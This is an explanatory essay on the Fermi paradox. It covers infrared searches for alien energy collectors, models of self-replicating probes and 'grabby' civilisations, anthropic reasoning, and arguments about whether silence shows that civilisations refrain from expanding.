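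In a later *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) used the James Webb Space Telescope to examine candidates D and E. The excess infrared came from galaxies billions of light-years away that happened to lie within about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) of each star. Only F still has no sign of contamination, which is weak evidence for collectors because Ren and colleagues had found no obvious sign of contamination for D or E either.

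Suazo and colleagues underestimated the number of these chance alignments in the original search. They applied the odds only to stars that WISE had detected at long wavelengths, which gave two or three cases. But WISE can detect a faint star at those wavelengths only because a galaxy lies behind it. Zackrisson and colleagues calculate that applying the same odds to all five million stars gives about 60 cases. They caution that this is too high, since other checks would have caught many of them.

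If all seven candidates are false alarms, at most about one star in 1.5 million has a detectable swarm today, according to *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026). This does not limit how many civilisations have ever built a swarm. If every star had a swarm for only 670 years out of ten billion, the survey would have about a 70 per cent chance of finding none. The same paper proposes searching a cubic metre of lunar soil for microscopic fragments of alien technology, which could reveal swarms that no longer exist.

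### How few launches would fill the universe

The searches look for large energy use, but self-replicating probes might fill space while using little energy. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping asks how many galaxies would have to launch such probes for them to have spread everywhere by now. The model has three parameters: the rate λ at which each galaxy launches probes, the probes' speed u, and the earliest possible launch time.

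Let X be the average number of launches whose probes would have reached a given galaxy by today. If launches are independent, the chance that none has arrived is e<sup>−X</sup>, so the filled fraction of the universe is

f = 1 − e<sup>−X</sup>.

X is easiest to work out in a universe that doesn't expand. Probes launched s years ago have filled a sphere of radius us. With n galaxies per unit of volume, adding up the possible launches over a total time T gives

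X = λT + (π/3)nλu<sup>3</sup>T<sup>4</sup>.

The first term counts launches from within the galaxy itself, and the second counts arrivals from elsewhere. For an expanding universe, Kipping uses

X = λT + (4π/3)nλu<sup>3</sup> ∫ D(t′)<sup>3</sup> dt′, with D(t′) = ∫ dt/a(t).

The first integral covers all possible launch times t′, and the second runs from t′ to today. The scale factor a(t) is the size of the universe at time t relative to its present size. Galaxies used to be closer together, so early probes could reach more of them than the simpler formula implies.

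To choose a start time, Kipping notes that rocky planets existed when the universe was 2.8 billion years old. If intelligent life always takes as long as it did on Earth, the first launches could have come 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang. Kipping considers a start at 4.5 billion years more realistic, because some planets probably formed earlier and life on some of them may have evolved faster.

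| Probe speed | Earliest launch after the Big Bang | Launches needed to fill half the universe |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of light speed | 7.3 billion years | One per 240,000 galaxies |
| A tenth of light speed | 4.5 billion years | One per million galaxies |
| Close to light speed | 4.5 billion years | One per billion galaxies |

X depends on the cube of the speed, which is why speed matters so much. Ten times as many launches would raise the filled fraction from 50 to 99.9 per cent, so the universe goes from mostly empty to almost full over a narrow range of launch rates.

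These numbers apply only to an aggressive kind of probe. In the model, probes never stop spreading, they cross the space between galaxies as easily as the space within them, and no new observers arise in the places they reach. A probe that landed on an asteroid and left Earth alone would not have stopped humans from evolving. Our existence is therefore evidence against probes that take over every habitable planet, but not against all self-replicating probes.

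### Grabby civilisations

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson, Martin and colleagues use a similar model to draw a bolder conclusion. Their "grabby" civilisations all expand at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control, and prevent others like themselves from arising there. The model's parameters are the rate at which these civilisations appear, their speed, and the number of "hard steps" needed to produce one.

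A hard step is an evolutionary change so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. If advanced life requires n hard steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to T<sup>n</sup>. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for ten times as long has a million times the chance. Earth's history gives a rough estimate of the number of steps. If e hard steps occurred during Earth's 5.4 billion habitable years, the expected time before the first step, between consecutive steps and after the last step is 5.4/(e + 1) billion years. Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left, which suggests about four steps. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, which suggests about twelve. Hanson and colleagues use six as a cautious middle value.

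Small stars can shine for trillions of years, so on this model nearly all advanced life should appear long after today, which would make humans surprisingly early. Hanson and colleagues explain this by proposing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so anyone who finds it still empty must have appeared before then. They estimate that such civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe and that our descendants could meet them in 200 million to two billion years.

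We might not have seen them because they travel nearly as fast as their light. If a civilisation starts expanding towards us from d light-years away at a fraction v of light speed, and we ignore the expansion of the universe, we can see it for

d(1/v − 1) years

before it arrives. From a billion light-years away, that is a billion years at half the speed of light, but only ten million at 99 per cent. Few observers would happen to live during such a short period.

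This model is relevant to whether civilisations lose interest in acquiring resources, because it also covers "quiet" civilisations that never become grabby. Hanson and colleagues assume that quiet civilisations last a million years on average. For even one other to have ever existed in our galaxy, the chance that a quiet civilisation becomes grabby must be below about one in 10,000. For one to exist here now, the chance must be below about one in ten million. So if the galaxy is full of contented civilisations, almost none of them ever becomes grabby. A chance that low could also mean that most civilisations die out early, which is why Hanson and colleagues consider it bad news for humanity.

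The model's weakest assumption is the hard steps. Kipping notes that Daniel Mills and colleagues have forcefully challenged it. They argued in 2025 that complex life may have appeared when it did because Earth's environment had only just become suitable, rather than because it had to wait for extremely unlikely events. In that case, the timing of life on Earth is little evidence of the number of hard steps, and humans may not be early. The estimate that grabby civilisations control nearly half the universe also assumes that they exist, though nobody has observed one, and that humanity appeared at a typical time for them to start.

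### Why our own existence is a biased observation

If expanders prevent new observers from arising, everyone who asks Fermi's question will live somewhere expanders have not reached. This is true whether expanders have filled none of the universe or 99.9 per cent of it, so we can infer less than it seems from finding our own planet free of them.

Philosophers of probability disagree about how much less. On one view, we should reason as if we had been picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. Kipping points out that an infinite universe would contain some observers no matter how full it was, so our existence in an empty region would hardly favour any value of f over another.

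Another view, the self-indication assumption, gives more weight to possible universes that contain more observers. Kipping supposes that civilisations arise in proportion to the launch rate λ and that new ones can arise only in the unfilled fraction e<sup>−kλ</sup>, where k combines the other quantities in the formula. The number of observers is then proportional to

λe<sup>−kλ</sup>,

which is greatest when kλ = 1. The universe would then be about 63 per cent full. On this reasoning, an empty neighbourhood is compatible with expansion being common elsewhere, and it gives no support to the idea that civilisations lose interest.

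The bias is weaker for distant galaxies. A civilisation that filled its own galaxy with energy collectors and went no further would not have stopped humans from evolving, so we could have seen it. The infrared surveys are therefore better evidence about expanding civilisations than our own survival, although they can detect only those that use a great deal of energy.

### What silence implies about motives

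Suppose that N civilisations have existed near enough and early enough for us to notice if they expanded, and that each independently had a chance q of producing visible expansion. The chance that we would see none is then (1 − q)<sup>N</sup>. For a thousand civilisations, that chance is tiny even if q is only 1 per cent, and it reaches one half only if q is about one in 1,400. Lost interest can therefore explain why we see no expansion in a crowded galaxy only if it is nearly universal, and assuming that it is commits the monocultural fallacy of treating all civilisations as alike. If there had been only two civilisations, we would probably see no expansion even if each had a 10 per cent chance of producing it.

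The table compares four possibilities that someone considers equally likely before looking at the sky.

| Civilisations | Chance that each expands | Chance of silence | Probability after finding silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 per cent | 81 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 2 | 0.01 per cent | 99.98 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 1,000 | 10 per cent | about 10<sup>−46</sup> | almost zero |
| 1,000 | 0.01 per cent | 90 per cent | 33 per cent |

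The probability that civilisations almost never expand rises from 50 to 70 per cent. The lack of visible civilisations is therefore some evidence for restraint of some kind, but most of the increase comes from ruling out a galaxy with many expanding civilisations. The probability would rise only to 58 per cent for someone who began with a 10 per cent chance that civilisations were numerous, and to 55 per cent for someone certain that they were few.

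A very low q could have causes other than civilisations losing interest in acquiring more resources. They might be afraid to expand, forbid expansion, destroy themselves first or run out of resources. Supporters of the claim have to divide the 70 per cent among all these explanations, and the lack of visible civilisations is no reason to prefer theirs.

Looking at other galaxies increases N by an amount that depends on whether expanders travel between galaxies. If they never do, the 100,000 galaxies that Wright and colleagues surveyed are separate trials. With an average of one civilisation per galaxy, fewer than about one civilisation in 33,000 could have come to use more than 85 per cent of its galaxy's starlight. If expanders do travel between galaxies, neighbouring galaxies will tend to be all full or all empty, so the survey amounts to far fewer trials. But Kipping's calculation then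 applies, and with one civilisation per galaxy, aggressive probes would fill half the universe if one civilisation in a million launched them.

All these limits weaken if civilisations are rare. If only one galaxy in a million has ever produced one, 100,000 galaxies would probably contain none, and their natural appearance would not be evidence of what civilisations want.

### Rarity and practical barriers

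The simplest rival explanation is that civilisations are rare. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord have argued that people find the lack of visible civilisations surprising partly because they multiply best guesses about the origin of life and intelligence without accounting for how uncertain each guess is. Suppose the expected number of other civilisations in our galaxy is equally likely to be 0.001, 0.1, 10 or 1,000. The average is about 250, which makes it seem astonishing that we see none. Yet there is about a 48 per cent chance that the galaxy contains no others, because two of the four possibilities make others unlikely.

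Practical barriers to expansion would also produce silence, whatever civilisations wanted. If dust destroys probes travelling between galaxies, Kipping's calculation no longer applies, but this would not explain the silence of our own galaxy. If machines can never copy themselves from raw rock, expansion within the galaxy becomes much harder too. Such barriers need only make expansion slower or rarer than the simple models assume.

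### Slow or patchy settlement

Settlers might have spread through much of the galaxy without reaching us. Jonathan Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues simulated this in 2019, limiting how far ships could travel and how often they could leave. They included the movement of stars, which helps settlements spread by carrying them past new neighbours. Even ships with modest abilities could fill the galaxy in much less time than its age. But when some planets were unsuitable and settlements eventually died out, the galaxy could reach a balance with many empty systems.

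A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose each settlement tries to found another at a rate g, succeeds only if the target is empty, and lasts for an average time L. The settled share of suitable systems, x, then levels off at

x = 1 − 1/(gL).

If each settlement makes an average of 1.25 attempts to settle another system in its lifetime, only a fifth of the systems are occupied at any time, compared with 90 per cent if each makes ten. Settlement would therefore be patchy only if settlements barely replaced themselves, which seems unlikely if they are rich and well defended. Kipping adds that unsuitable planets would affect self-replicating probes much less, because probes don't need a pleasant climate.

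We are also unlikely to observe a galaxy while it is still being settled. Wright and colleagues note that settlers travelling at between a thousandth and a hundredth of light speed would cross a galaxy within about 100 million years. That is around 1 per cent of a typical galaxy's age, so nearly every galaxy should be either untouched or as settled as it will ever be.

### Expansion that is hard to see

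Sergey Ivliev's *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that civilisations that expand successfully would be quiet. In its example, a 10-kilogram probe travelling at a hundredth of light speed would carry about 4.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> joules of kinetic energy, roughly what sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of collectors in nine hours. A civilisation launching one a year could reach the 10,000 or so nearest stars within about 20,000 years. If each successful probe built two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion sites within a few million years.

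Infrared surveys would not notice a network of sites that each used little power. Even if a billion sites each used as much power as humanity does today, their combined waste heat would be about a twenty-thousandth of the Sun's output. The most sensitive survey could detect a billion sites in another galaxy as bright as ours only if each used about as much power as the Sun gives off. A civilisation that built such a low-power network would still have expanded, so the lack of detected waste heat can't show that civilisations stay at home.

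Ivliev replies partly to the astronomer Sergey Popov, who proposed in 2026 that civilisations will hand their most complex decisions to AI systems. Such systems might see no point in expansion motivated by prestige or romance. Ivliev answers that they would still want scientific knowledge and insurance against extinction.

Yet Ivliev doesn't think that quiet probes fill the galaxy. Once civilisations have industry that can run and extend itself in space, Ivliev expects some expansion to be so useful that at least one of them would choose it. Its probes should then have reached the solar system, but nobody has found any there. Ivliev therefore concludes that no old, stable civilisation within reach ever developed such industry. This is a version of the rarity explanation.

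How much the lack of visible alien civilisations shows depends on how well people have searched. Vidal and colleagues point out that something travelling at a tenth of light speed could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since Earth formed. They also cite research suggesting that erosion and the movement of Earth's crust would probably destroy artefacts more than about four million years old. A single visit at a random time in Earth's history would have less than a one in a thousand chance of falling within the last four million years. Traces could last much longer on the Moon or an asteroid, but people have examined only a tiny part of those surfaces closely enough to find a 10-kilogram probe.
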